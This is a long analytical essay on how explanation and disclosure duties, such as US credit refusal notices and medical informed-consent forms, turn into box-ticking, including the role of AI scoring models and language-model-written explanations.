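# When explanation requirements become box-ticking in deployed AI systems

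## What an explanation requirement is and when compliance becomes empty

An explanation requirement is a duty to tell someone why or how an organisation reached a decision about them. Lenders in the United States have had such a duty since the 1970s, and European data protection law places a related one on organisations that make automated decisions about people. Both are disclosure rules, which oblige one party to give another information, such as the risks of an operation, the interest rate on a loan, or what a website does with personal data. An old complaint about disclosure rules is that an organisation can comply fully and leave its readers no better informed. This complaint matters more now that organisations make or prepare many decisions with AI systems and language models can write the explanations too.

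Suppose a woman who has a salary and rents out a room asks a bank for a loan of $20,000. The bank's scoring model turns her down, and a week later she gets a letter with one line of reasons: "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The line is true, and it names a specific principal reason, as US credit rules require. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) explains that those rules reject a letter that cites only the lender's internal standards or a failed score, and hers does neither. The bank has a copy on file to show an examiner. But the woman cannot tell whether the bank counted the rent, how far short she fell, or whether it would have lent her $15,000, so she has nothing to dispute and no idea what to do next.

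The bank is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions, whether or not it built the system. If the bank had a language model assess the application and then explain the result, the letter would contain a self-explanation, which is the model's own written account of why it gave an answer or took an action. Box-ticking is compliance that meets a duty's checkable requirements without serving its purpose. Chung and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, fear that AI law will become what they call box-ticking, with legal thresholds displacing scientific standards and the public trusting explanations that do not deserve it. An explanation is informative, rather than empty, if it leaves its reader better able to predict, contest or change the decision.

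### What explanations are for

Lawmakers usually want explanations to serve several purposes. People want to understand what happened to them, even when they can do nothing about it. Some want to contest the decision, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right to do so after certain automated decisions, as well as the rights to human intervention and to express their point of view. Others only need to correct an error, such as a missing payslip, which they can do without arguing that a bank's policy is unfair. A loan applicant may also want to know what she could do differently, such as paying off a credit card or asking for a smaller loan.

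The last purpose is supervision by others, and a case from the Netherlands shows what happens without it. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims. The algorithm disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the state took thousands of children into foster care. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. They also reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so", which was phrased as a reason but gave nobody anything to act on.

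Busuioc and colleagues focus on who controls the account. They use "disclosure" more narrowly than usual, to mean releasing the documents and data themselves. In an explanation, by contrast, the party under scrutiny describes something it keeps hidden, so nobody outside can check the description. They worry that once a law accepts explanations, deployers gain an excuse for keeping everything else closed. They concede that raw records are harder to read, but journalists, academics and campaign groups can read them on behalf of the people affected and test the official explanation against them. The argument is strong for supervision, but it does less for the woman with the letter, who needs a few clear sentences about her own case and has no use for the bank's data. A deployer can therefore meet the supervisor's needs without meeting hers, or the reverse.

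### Four conditions

To serve any of these purposes, an explanation must be specific to the case, accurate about the decision, understood by its reader, and usable. A document can fail to meet any of these conditions and still look complete.

An explanation isn't specific if the same text would fit every refused applicant. Chung and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model works overall, from local ones, which describe how it treated one case. A bank could accurately describe its scoring model in four pages without explaining why it refused a particular applicant. That description might help her before she applies, but it is nearly useless afterwards.

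The truth of a reason is harder to check from outside, because a false reason reads exactly like a true one. A large model's output depends on a great many interacting quantities, and the methods that calculate reasons afterwards have to simplify. Chung and colleagues conclude that even the best of these methods often give erroneous, misleading or incomplete results. So a bank may, in good faith, print a reason that played no part in the refusal. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a stated reason matches what caused the output.

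Whether an explanation is understandable depends on the reader as well as the text. "Debt-to-income ratio above threshold" is clear enough to a loan officer, for example. Chung and colleagues note that consumer laws imply a reader of average education, whereas a company defending its system in a liability suit might need to publish datasets and methods. A single document is unlikely to meet both needs.

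The woman's letter meets the first three conditions, at least roughly, but fails on use. A usable version would give the income figure the bank relied on, the amount it would have lent on that figure, and somewhere to send proof of the rent.

A checker who has only the letter can see that someone filled in the reason field and that the sentences are short. To judge whether the stated reason is true, the checker also needs the record of the decision. To find out whether people understand the letter, the checker has to test it on readers, and to find out whether it is useful, the checker has to have someone try to act on it. These checks take more work than looking at the letter, which is a large part of why box-ticking is so easy to fall into.

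### A thousand refusals

Some arithmetic shows how much a complete-looking set of letters can leave out. Say a bank refuses 1,000 people. Low income caused 500 of the refusals, a short credit history 300, and a fraud flag 200. Before opening her letter, an applicant who knows these proportions is still uncertain which cause was hers. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is what a yes-or-no question settles when both answers are equally likely. Here the uncertainty is

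−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits,

or about one and a half well-chosen questions. A perfect set of letters removes all of it. Other ways of writing the letters do worse:

| What the bank sends | Letters that name the true cause | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Low income" to everyone | 500 | 0 bits |
| One of the three reasons at random, in the proportions 50/30/20 | about 380 | 0 bits |
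| The true cause, except that people with a fraud flag get "short credit history" | 800 | 1 bit |
| The true cause to everyone | 1,000 | 1.49 bits |

The identical letter is worthless because the bank would have sent it whatever the cause of the refusal. The random letters are just as uninformative, though they look much better because they vary from person to person and each gives a definite reason. Of the roughly 500 people whose letter gave "low income" as the reason, the bank refused about 250 over income, 150 over credit history and 100 over a fraud flag, which are the same proportions as among all the applicants it refused. Counting correct letters doesn't reveal the problem, because the identical letter is right more often than the random ones even though readers learn nothing about their own refusal from either.

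A real bank might drift into the practice in the third row, since it has some reason not to tip off fraudsters. Measured in bits, this practice keeps two thirds of the information. But it gives 200 people a false reason, and anyone the bank flagged by mistake may spend a year building up a credit history for nothing. That harm is not visible in an average over 1,000 letters. Bits also measure only the first two conditions, specificity and truth, so a letter in a code that no applicant could read would, in principle, carry the full 1.49 bits.

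### How form comes to replace substance

Sociologists described this kind of empty compliance long before anyone required AI systems to explain their decisions. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because the society around them regards these as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and money, whether or not the work improves. The procedures often interfere with the work, so organisations "decouple" the two. They keep the formal structure visible, let the work proceed independently of it, and avoid figures that would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore data on cure rates. Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan regard that confidence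 as honest and often sensible.

Their argument is theoretical, and it applies best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. They point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but legal action cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. Refusal letters are also hard to judge, because each applicant sees one letter and no decision record. On this theory, one would expect lenders to send letters reliably but seldom find out whether anyone learnt anything from them.

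Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, added the claim that judges eventually take their idea of compliance from the organisations they judge. US civil rights statutes forbid discrimination at work but do not require any particular internal structure. Employers responded with grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. As these spread, lawyers recommended them, and judges began to treat their mere existence as evidence of fair treatment. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that judges deferred to such structures more and more over the decades.

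Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then tested whether this affected who won. They took a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, and counted a judge as deferring when the opinion treated a structure as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate. Judges deferred to about half of the structures they relied on or assessed, and employers were much more likely to win when they did. The analysis controls for the judge's politics and many features of the case, but it cannot fully separate cause from effect, since a judge already inclined towards the employer may cite the structure to justify that decision.

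Krieger and colleagues describe a decision that shows this logic, *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000). An employee alleged harassment by her supervisor. Her employer's policy required her to report it first to that same supervisor and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged the reporting problem but ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do". A court that reasoned the same way about explanations would accept the existence of the bank's letter as proof that the bank had explained itself.

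*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, lists three things that feed symbolic compliance in Edelman's account: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries between the statute and the people it governs. Explanation requirements seem to have all three. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" but sets no test of what is meaningful. Chung and colleagues complain about one kind of intermediary, companies that already sell half-baked explanation and governance products to firms anxious about the new laws.

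Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, warned in 1997 of a society that "invests too heavily in shallow rituals of verification" and neglects its other ways of finding things out (quoted in Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, *Regulating Aged Care*, 2007). Such audits reassure people. An auditor who samples the bank's files and finds a letter in each can report full compliance, and would report the same for every row of the table above.

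The field evidence comes from Braithwaite and colleagues, who studied nursing home inspection in the United States, England and Australia from the 1980s into the 2000s. They took the term ritualism from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it for accepting the approved means to a goal while losing all focus on the goal. In one dismal American home, inspectors had earlier insisted that staff write goals into each resident's care plan. The goals staff wrote included "Smoke in room only 3 days a week." In their book, Braithwaite and colleagues call this documentation ritualism, which they define as getting the documents right and the care wrong.

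Their distinct contribution is to show how a good measure stops working once people know that it counts. Ticking off each resident who attends an activity can work well in a research study, where attendance tracks the quality of the programme. When inspectors adopt the measure, homes wheel sleeping residents into the room to raise the count. In the same way, a regulator that objects to a bank's identical letters and asks for varied ones may get the random letters in the table's second row.

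More detailed rules did not help either. By 1986 American homes faced over 500 federal standards and, in most states, at least as many state ones. Inspectors could not keep them all in mind, so they wrote up the problems they had noticed and ticked the remaining standards as met without reading them. Australian inspectors at the time had 31 broad standards, and independent raters agreed closely on a home's total score, with coefficients between 0.93 and 0.96. Braithwaite and colleagues credit the short list, but the Australian teams also debated the evidence on every standard. A short list makes that debate possible but does not guarantee it, so the number of rules cannot fully explain the agreement.

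None of this proves that explanation requirements must fail, though the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider come close to saying so about mandated disclosure in general. In *Performing Regulation*, Heimer and Gazley observed plenty of ritual in inspections at five heavily regulated HIV clinics, but they also saw carefully prepared performances become more cooperative as inspectors and staff began to work out together how a rule should apply to the clinic's actual practice. Five clinics is a small sample, and those inspectors were there in person and could ask follow-up questions, whereas an applicant who receives a refusal by post usually has no meeting at which to discuss it.

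## Informed consent in medicine

Unlike a refused loan applicant, a patient facing surgery has a conversation with someone who can answer questions. American informed consent law began with rules about that conversation. Within about twenty years, a signed form had become the standard evidence that the conversation took place, and institutions drafted their forms for that purpose.

### From the conversation to the signature

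The phrase "informed consent" appears in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, a 1957 decision of the California Court of Appeal. Doctors had injected dye into Martin Salgo's aorta to X-ray it, and they admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. The court held that a doctor who withholds facts a patient needs for "an intelligent consent" risks liability. It also wanted doctors to use some discretion, because a list of every remote risk might frighten a patient away from a nearly safe operation, but it gave them little guidance on how to balance discretion with disclosure.

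In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the duty in detail. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, put the risk of paralysis from the operation at about one percent and did not mention it. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". She reached the hospital after the surgery and signed a consent form. The next day her son fell from his bed, and within hours he could not move his legs.

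Most American courts that recognised a duty to disclose asked only whether the doctor had told the patient what doctors customarily told patients. The D.C. Circuit rejected that test and held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find significant. But a footnote adds that the doctor meets this duty by making "a reasonable effort to convey sufficient information", even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, does not fully understand it. That is fair to doctors, who cannot control what a patient takes in. The judges also expected this limit on the duty to matter little, since only an exceptional patient would not at least roughly understand a plain explanation. Still, it meant that later courts would ask what the doctor had said, and a signed form is convenient proof of that.

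State legislatures soon gave the form legal weight. Florida passed its consent statute in 1975, and by 1983 the statute made a signed consent conclusive, absent fraud, if the doctor had also given adequate information. In *Parikh v. Cunningham* (1986), the patient had signed a release stating that her surgeon had explained the risks. The trial judge left out the condition about adequate information and told the jury that a competent person's signature settled the matter. The jury found for the surgeon. The Supreme Court of Florida ordered a new trial on consent because jurors first had to decide whether the surgeon had informed her. The court refused the kind of deference that Krieger and colleagues found in employment cases, but it corrected the error only after a jury had reached a verdict under the wrong instruction.

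Under the *Florida Medical Consent Law* (Florida Statutes, 2024), a signature now raises only a presumption of valid consent, which the patient can rebut. The test is still whether a "reasonable individual" would have understood the information, so a court can uphold consent without finding out what the actual patient understood.

Washington State goes further by treating a signed consent form as evidence of informed consent unless the patient can disprove it. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *RCW 7.70.060 Consent form*, the form must describe the treatment, its alternatives and its serious risks to count as evidence. The patient needs stronger proof if she discussed the choice with the help of an approved decision aid and signed an acknowledgment of "shared decision making". That acknowledgment must include a statement that she understands the risks, so her signature becomes evidence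 that she understood them. A doctor who uses no form loses only this protection, because the patient cannot cite the missing form as proof that the doctor failed to inform her.

### Why the forms grew

The D.C. Circuit conceded that no bright line separates significant risks from trivial ones. Among the decisions it cited, one required disclosure of a 1% chance of hearing loss, while another excused a doctor for not disclosing a 1.5% chance of losing an eye, so a cautious lawyer would list both risks.

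Medical research adds another layer of drafting, because a committee called an institutional review board must approve each study before it starts. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) points out that the board must also approve the exact wording researchers use to ask for consent. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) notes that boards cannot oversee conversations between staff and participants, so they assess only the form. Many boards insist on their institution's standard paragraphs, which average 463 words at an 11th-grade reading level. (Reading grades use the length of words and sentences to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs.) A board can easily spot a missing paragraph on privacy, but it cannot tell from the draft whether anyone will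 read the form.

Consent forms became very long. Those for the final-stage COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words, according to Emanuel and colleagues. They also cite a 2024 study that found the average research consent form was written at an 11th-grade reading level, in a country where 54% of adults read below a sixth-grade level. *A Modern History of Informed Consent and the Role of Key Information* (2021) describes a consent process centred on a document that records investigators' attempts to provide the required elements.

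### What patients understand

The largest body of measurements also comes from research. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of people asked to join real trials, or of their parents or guardians. About 76% knew that they could withdraw at any time, and 67% understood the risks and side effects. Only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they got (randomisation). These proportions had not risen in 30 years.

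People who cannot name a single risk are evidently more common than the D.C. Circuit supposed. The figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because some researchers questioned participants more than a year after they had consented, when they may have forgotten what they once knew. But a later systematic review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also found that patients' understanding was limited.

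Patients seldom notice what they have not understood. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* (2022) compared trial participants with patients in routine care at one cancer centre. Most reported high comprehension, and on average they rated the amount of information "just right". Yet 20% of each group could not name their cancer diagnosis correctly.

Some studies report much better scores, but the scores depend heavily on the questions. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), people in Romania averaged 6.81 out of 8 on a standardised scenario. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), participants got about 90% of eleven factual questions right, but only about 35% of them correctly answered the one question that required an inference. A single question is weak evidence, but it suggests that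 people may be able to repeat a form's contents without being able to use them, as a decision about treatment requires.

### The key information rule

Since January 2019, the US Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, has required consent to begin with a "concise and focused" presentation of key information. This is the information that would best help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* (2020) explains that the aim was to put the most important facts first instead of burying them in pages of tables.

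The rule also requires a presentation that "facilitates comprehension", but it does not prescribe topics or layout, or require anyone to test the text on readers. In its commentary, the government suggests five subjects: the voluntary nature of the research, its purpose and procedures, its risks, its benefits, and the alternatives. A federal advisory committee added a list of questions to help drafters and warned them not to use it as a checklist.

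Gelinas, Morrell and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov*, collected forms from 102 federally funded treatment trials and found an identifiable key information section in 76. These sections were short, averaging 1.3 pages, or a tenth of the whole form. They were hardly easier to read, with an average reading grade level of 9.6 against 10.0 for the full forms. More of the sections met the common target of eighth grade or below (42%, against 14% of the full forms), but 28% were harder to read than the form they introduced.

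One section in five left out the main reasons to join the study, and 14% left out the main reasons not to, although the section's only stated purpose under the rule is to give those reasons. The sample is small compared with the 2,535 trials that Gelinas and colleagues thought the rule covered, and they did not test comprehension. Even so, institutions seem to have done better on the part of the rule that a reviewer can check by counting pages than on the part that requires judgment.

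A weak opening section could even leave readers worse off. Emanuel and colleagues report that participants routinely ignore a standard form when a short summary accompanies it, so they may never learn what the summary omits.

### Which remedies improved understanding

Emanuel and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of shorter forms. They took a 21-page form from a stroke-prevention trial, rewrote it in plain language with risk tables and timelines, and cut it to 14 pages. They also made a three-page version from a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had drafted in 2024. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three versions online and answer 14 questions without looking back at it.

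| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The 14-page form raised the average score by almost two questions out of 14. The three-page form did not do significantly better than the original, so brevity alone is a poor target. Because the 14-page form changed the wording, layout and length together, the trial cannot show which change helped most. The readers were also healthy volunteers imagining themselves as patients, and the 14-page form did not particularly help people with less education. The last row of the table shows that nearly all readers felt informed, including those who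 had read the original form, most of whom could not identify the drug's most common risk. This should worry anyone who evaluates disclosures by asking readers whether they feel informed.

Videos have done less well. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026) reports a randomised trial that added a film of a physician, a film of a patient, or an animation to a written consent. With the text alone, 87.3% of people reached the passing score of five out of seven, compared with 83.9% to 87.2% in the video groups. The videos did not improve the pass rate, though it was already high enough to leave little room for improvement. The paediatric rheumatology study also found no difference between video and paper.

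In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (2026), 91 people with limited English went through a simulated consent process for cancer drugs. Of those given a bilingual form, 60.0% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 34.8% of those given an English-only form. The groups were small, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

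None of these trials tested teach-back, in which the patient restates the information in her own words and the doctor corrects any gaps. In principle, teach-back addresses the problem directly, because a note of the exchange would record what the patient understood as well as what the doctor provided. Longer conversations could also matter. Emanuel and colleagues accept that a discussion with staff, which their trial did not include, might remove every difference between their three forms.

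### Forms rewritten by language models

Hospitals can now use language models to simplify their consent forms cheaply. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, describes a study in which GPT-4 cut the median reading grade of consent forms at 15 academic medical centres from 13.9 to 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model shortened the sentences, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. None of the rewriting studies discussed in the review showed that patients understood more.

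Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, had an open model, Mistral 8x22B, write key information sections for four studies, with instructions adapted to follow an 18-item checklist for such sections. Eight evaluators, all co-authors of the paper, graded the results against the same checklist, and no patients took part in the grading. The model's sections scored 90.6% for "understandability" and the human-written ones 67.2%. Most of those items concern whether the text contains something, such as a statement that participation is voluntary. "Actionability" depended on a single item, whether the text describes how to give consent, and there the model scored 100% and the humans zero. These results are good evidence that a model can write to a checklist, which is as useful for box-ticking as it is for drafting.

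Letting patients ask a model questions looks more promising. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review from September 2026, describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask GPT-3 questions understood the risks significantly better than those who had the usual consent talk with a physician, although both groups were about equally satisfied. The benefit came from asking questions and getting answers, so the trial does not show that a rewritten consent form would work as well.

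### What a form does besides inform

A consent form can be worth having even if patients absorb little of it, because it marks a point at which they can say no. The D.C. Circuit noted that operating on someone without authority can amount to battery in common law, so the signature gives permission as well as recording a disclosure. Washington State lets patients sign a statement that they choose not to be informed, which makes sense only if consent has some value apart from knowledge. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* (2020) questions whether ethical research always requires the participant's understanding, using emergency obstetric care as its context.

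The pooled figures from Tam and colleagues give this defence some support because participants understood the freedom to withdraw better than any other element. But about a quarter still did not understand it, and a form meant mainly to protect that freedom could state it on one page. Patients would also need to receive the form before treatment, unlike the one Canterbury's mother signed. The defence is weaker still for a letter refusing credit, because the bank has already decided by the time the applicant reads it and she has no offer to accept or refuse.

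## Reasons for refusing credit, and other financial disclosures

A letter refusing credit, legally called an adverse action notice, is only as useful as the reasons it gives. American lenders have had a duty to give reasons since the 1970s. Because many of them decide by adding up points, this is probably the longest-running duty to explain a statistical decision.

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which turns the act into detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers both. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says the notices are meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate unnoticed and to help applicants improve their credit or get mistakes corrected. Lenders must give a notice when they refuse an application. They must also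 give one when they close an account or worsen its terms, unless they do the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class.

### What the notice must contain

Regulation B requires a statement of reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Under the commentary, if a scoring system marked someone down for the age of her car, the lender must name the age of the car, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A lender that had enough data to decide may not give an incomplete application as the reason.

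The commentary sets much weaker requirements for whether the applicant can use what she reads. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough, rather than "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that the residence was too short, but they might not be able to interpret "age of automobile", since an old car could suggest a lack of money and a new one a large car loan. The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also does not require lenders to test their notices on readers.

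The regulation also allows a lender to leave out the reasons and instead tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to reply. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of ten sample forms, includes a letter of this kind. Proper use of that letter counts as full compliance, even if no applicant ever asks for the reasons.

### The checklist

The best-known sample, form C-1, is a checklist of 23 reasons and a blank marked "Other". One of the listed reasons is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", the only reason given to the woman who wanted $20,000. Lenders who use the form properly satisfy the duty to state reasons, so they have a strong incentive to stay close to its wording.

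Under the appendix, a lender does not comply by ticking the nearest printed reason if that reason does not describe the factor it used. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" and cannot tick the printed "insufficient number of credit references provided".

Another sample, form C-4, would have served the woman better. It combines the refusal with a counteroffer and has a space for the terms the lender would offer. If the bank had used it, she might have learnt that she could borrow $15,000. Under the regulation, the lender decides whether to make a counteroffer.

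Many notices include a second set of reasons. When a lender relies on a credit score from a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the agency's score, whereas the reasons under Regulation B explain the lender's decision, and under the commentary, a lender may not substitute one for the other. An applicant could easily confuse the two. She might read "number of recent inquiries" beneath her score and stop applying for cards, when the bank had refused her because of her income.

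The most useful part of the letter comes from the same act. It lists the agency's name and address, and states the applicant's right to a free copy of her file within 60 days and her right to dispute errors in it. These rights help someone whose file shows a debt she has already paid, but they don't help the woman with the lodger, who needs to question the bank's own calculation of her income.

### Choosing a reason from a scorecard

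A lender attaches a reason code, which is a standard phrase from a fixed list, to each item it scores. When an application fails, the lender compares the applicant's points on each item with a benchmark, ranks the shortfalls, and prints the phrases for the largest ones in the refusal letter.

The commentary names two acceptable benchmarks. One is the average score on each item among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The other is the average among all applicants. Suppose a lender scores three items, sets the pass mark at 60, and receives an application that earns 45 points:

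| | Income | Credit history | Card use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Average of those who barely pass | 24 | 13 | 23 | 60 |
| Shortfall against them | 4 | 3 | **8** | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 18 | 22 | 70 |
| Shortfall against them | **10** | 8 | 7 | 25 |

The applicant's main problem is card use when the lender compares her with people who barely passed. When it compares her with all applicants, her main problem is income, and card use ranks last. The lender can lawfully give either reason for the same refusal, and she will not know which comparison it made. The sample letter for scored applications lists the reasons "you did not score well compared with other applicants" without specifying which applicants.

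Both letters would be true, because each compares the applicant with a different group. The first is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, which is how she differs from people who barely qualified, but it would not tell her how to get the loan. If she raised her card-use score to the level of those who barely qualified, she would gain 8 points and still be 7 short. Matching the average applicant's income would gain her 10 points and leave her 5 short. She would need to do both, and the rule does not require the lender to tell her so.

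The main reason can change even if the applicant and the scorecard stay the same. Suppose the lender advertises in a poorer area and the average income score among all applicants falls from 30 to 27. The applicant's income shortfall drops to 7, which is less than her credit history shortfall of 8, so credit history becomes the main reason. Under the commentary, lenders may calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it. A lender using old averages would therefore still give income as the main reason, while one using current averages would give credit history.

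With only three items on the scorecard, a lender could avoid choosing among reasons by printing all three. Everyone who fell short on all of them would then get the same letter, which is a milder version of sending "low income" to everyone. With a longer scorecard, a lender that follows the advice to stop at four reasons has to leave some out, and the benchmark determines which ones the applicant sees.

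An auditor checking a letter therefore needs the points, the averages and the lender's choice of benchmark. For a scorecard, the check then takes a few subtractions. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either of the two methods. Since the two methods can disagree completely about the main reason, that standard gives a lender with a more complicated model considerable latitude in the reasons it gives.

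### The circulars on AI models

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), one of two CFPB circulars on complicated models, states that lenders still owe specific reasons when their algorithms prevent them from identifying any. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported the agency's conclusion that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

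The 2023 circular took up the checklist. Some models draw on data from outside the application and the credit file, such as where people shop, and few applicants would guess that such data mattered. The CFPB argued that specific reasons matter even more in these cases, because the lender need not explain how a factor bears on repayment. Its examples show how it would have judged particular phrases:

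| What the lender relied on | What it wrote | The CFPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's profession | "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | Would likely fail the duty |
| The kinds of shops a cardholder used | "Purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" | Likely insufficient; the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods |

The phrase in the first row is the one the woman received. If the bank's model had marked her down for her occupation, her letter would probably have been unlawful, and it would have looked exactly the same. (Occupation is not an exotic factor. The sample letter for scored applications lists "type of occupation" among its reasons.)

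The CFPB's online list *Withdrawn Guidance* includes both circulars, with the date 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 67 withdrawn guidance documents. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, so their withdrawal left the duty in place. The act still requires specific reasons, the commentary still requires accurate ones, and the appendix still forbids ticking the closest phrase.

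Lenders and applicants did lose the examples. The commentary doesn't settle whether "purchasing history" is specific enough, so a lender can now defend that reason more easily. The blunt statement that a lender may not use a model it can't explain is also gone, although it is hard to see how such a lender could comply with the act anyway.

Liput's July 2026 trade article, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" that restates the duty. The CFPB's log of publications, *Recent updates*, lists no such document, and the number may be a mistake for 2022-03.

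### What examiners found at auto lenders

Four months before the withdrawal, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) described examinations of companies that made car loans using AI scoring models, some with more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, including in how they selected the reasons to give when a model's score led to the refusal. They also had not validated that their selection process produced accurate results.

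Examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate their methods for identifying the main reasons for refusing credit. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation efforts, and examiners were still reviewing those reports at publication. The agency keeps lenders anonymous and uses the plural even when a finding concerns only one, so readers can't tell how common the problem was.

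The examiners found that the lenders had no good evidence that the reasons in their letters were right, though they did not report that the reasons were wrong. No reader of the letters could have detected this lack of evidence. The remedy, a new policy and a validation report, could also become box-ticking. Whether it does depends on how closely the examiners read these documents and whether they rerun the tests.

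Validation is difficult here partly because each printed reason can cover many variables, and the way a lender groups them can decide which reason ranks first. A thousand variables shared among the 23 printed reasons would average more than 40 per reason. Suppose an applicant falls 5 points short on a single income variable and 1 point short on each of ten variables about card use. Income is the main reason if the lender ranks the variables separately, but if it adds up the card variables first, card use outranks income by 10 points to 5. The appendix tells lenders to keep factors separate if they consider them separately, but it was plainly written for a loan officer weighing a few factors such as bank references.

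In many AI models the inputs also interact, so a variable has no fixed number of points to compare with an average. Lenders then use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method calculates after the model has produced a decision. The CFPB accepted that lenders may rely on these explanations if they can validate their accuracy.

The same round of examinations found that auto lenders kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without assessing whether or how much it did. Such a lender may be able to name the variable that led to a denial without knowing why the model includes it. At credit card lenders, examiners investigating discrimination used open-source tools to build alternative versions of the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found versions that seemed able to reduce racial disparities while predicting about as well. They did not test the lenders' stated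 reasons for refusing credit, but examiners with that much access could.

### Changes since the withdrawal

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects the duty to give reasons, but removing the effects test makes a notice less useful for challenging discrimination. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it fell much harder on a protected group. An applicant who read "type of occupation" in her notice and suspected such a pattern therefore had a federal argument, but she now needs another legal basis for a challenge.

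Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two civil rights and community groups challenged the amendments in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October. Another law firm, Steptoe, expects state enforcement and private lawsuits to take over much of the work of federal supervision. Its analysis, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, cites a settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student lender that had used AI models.

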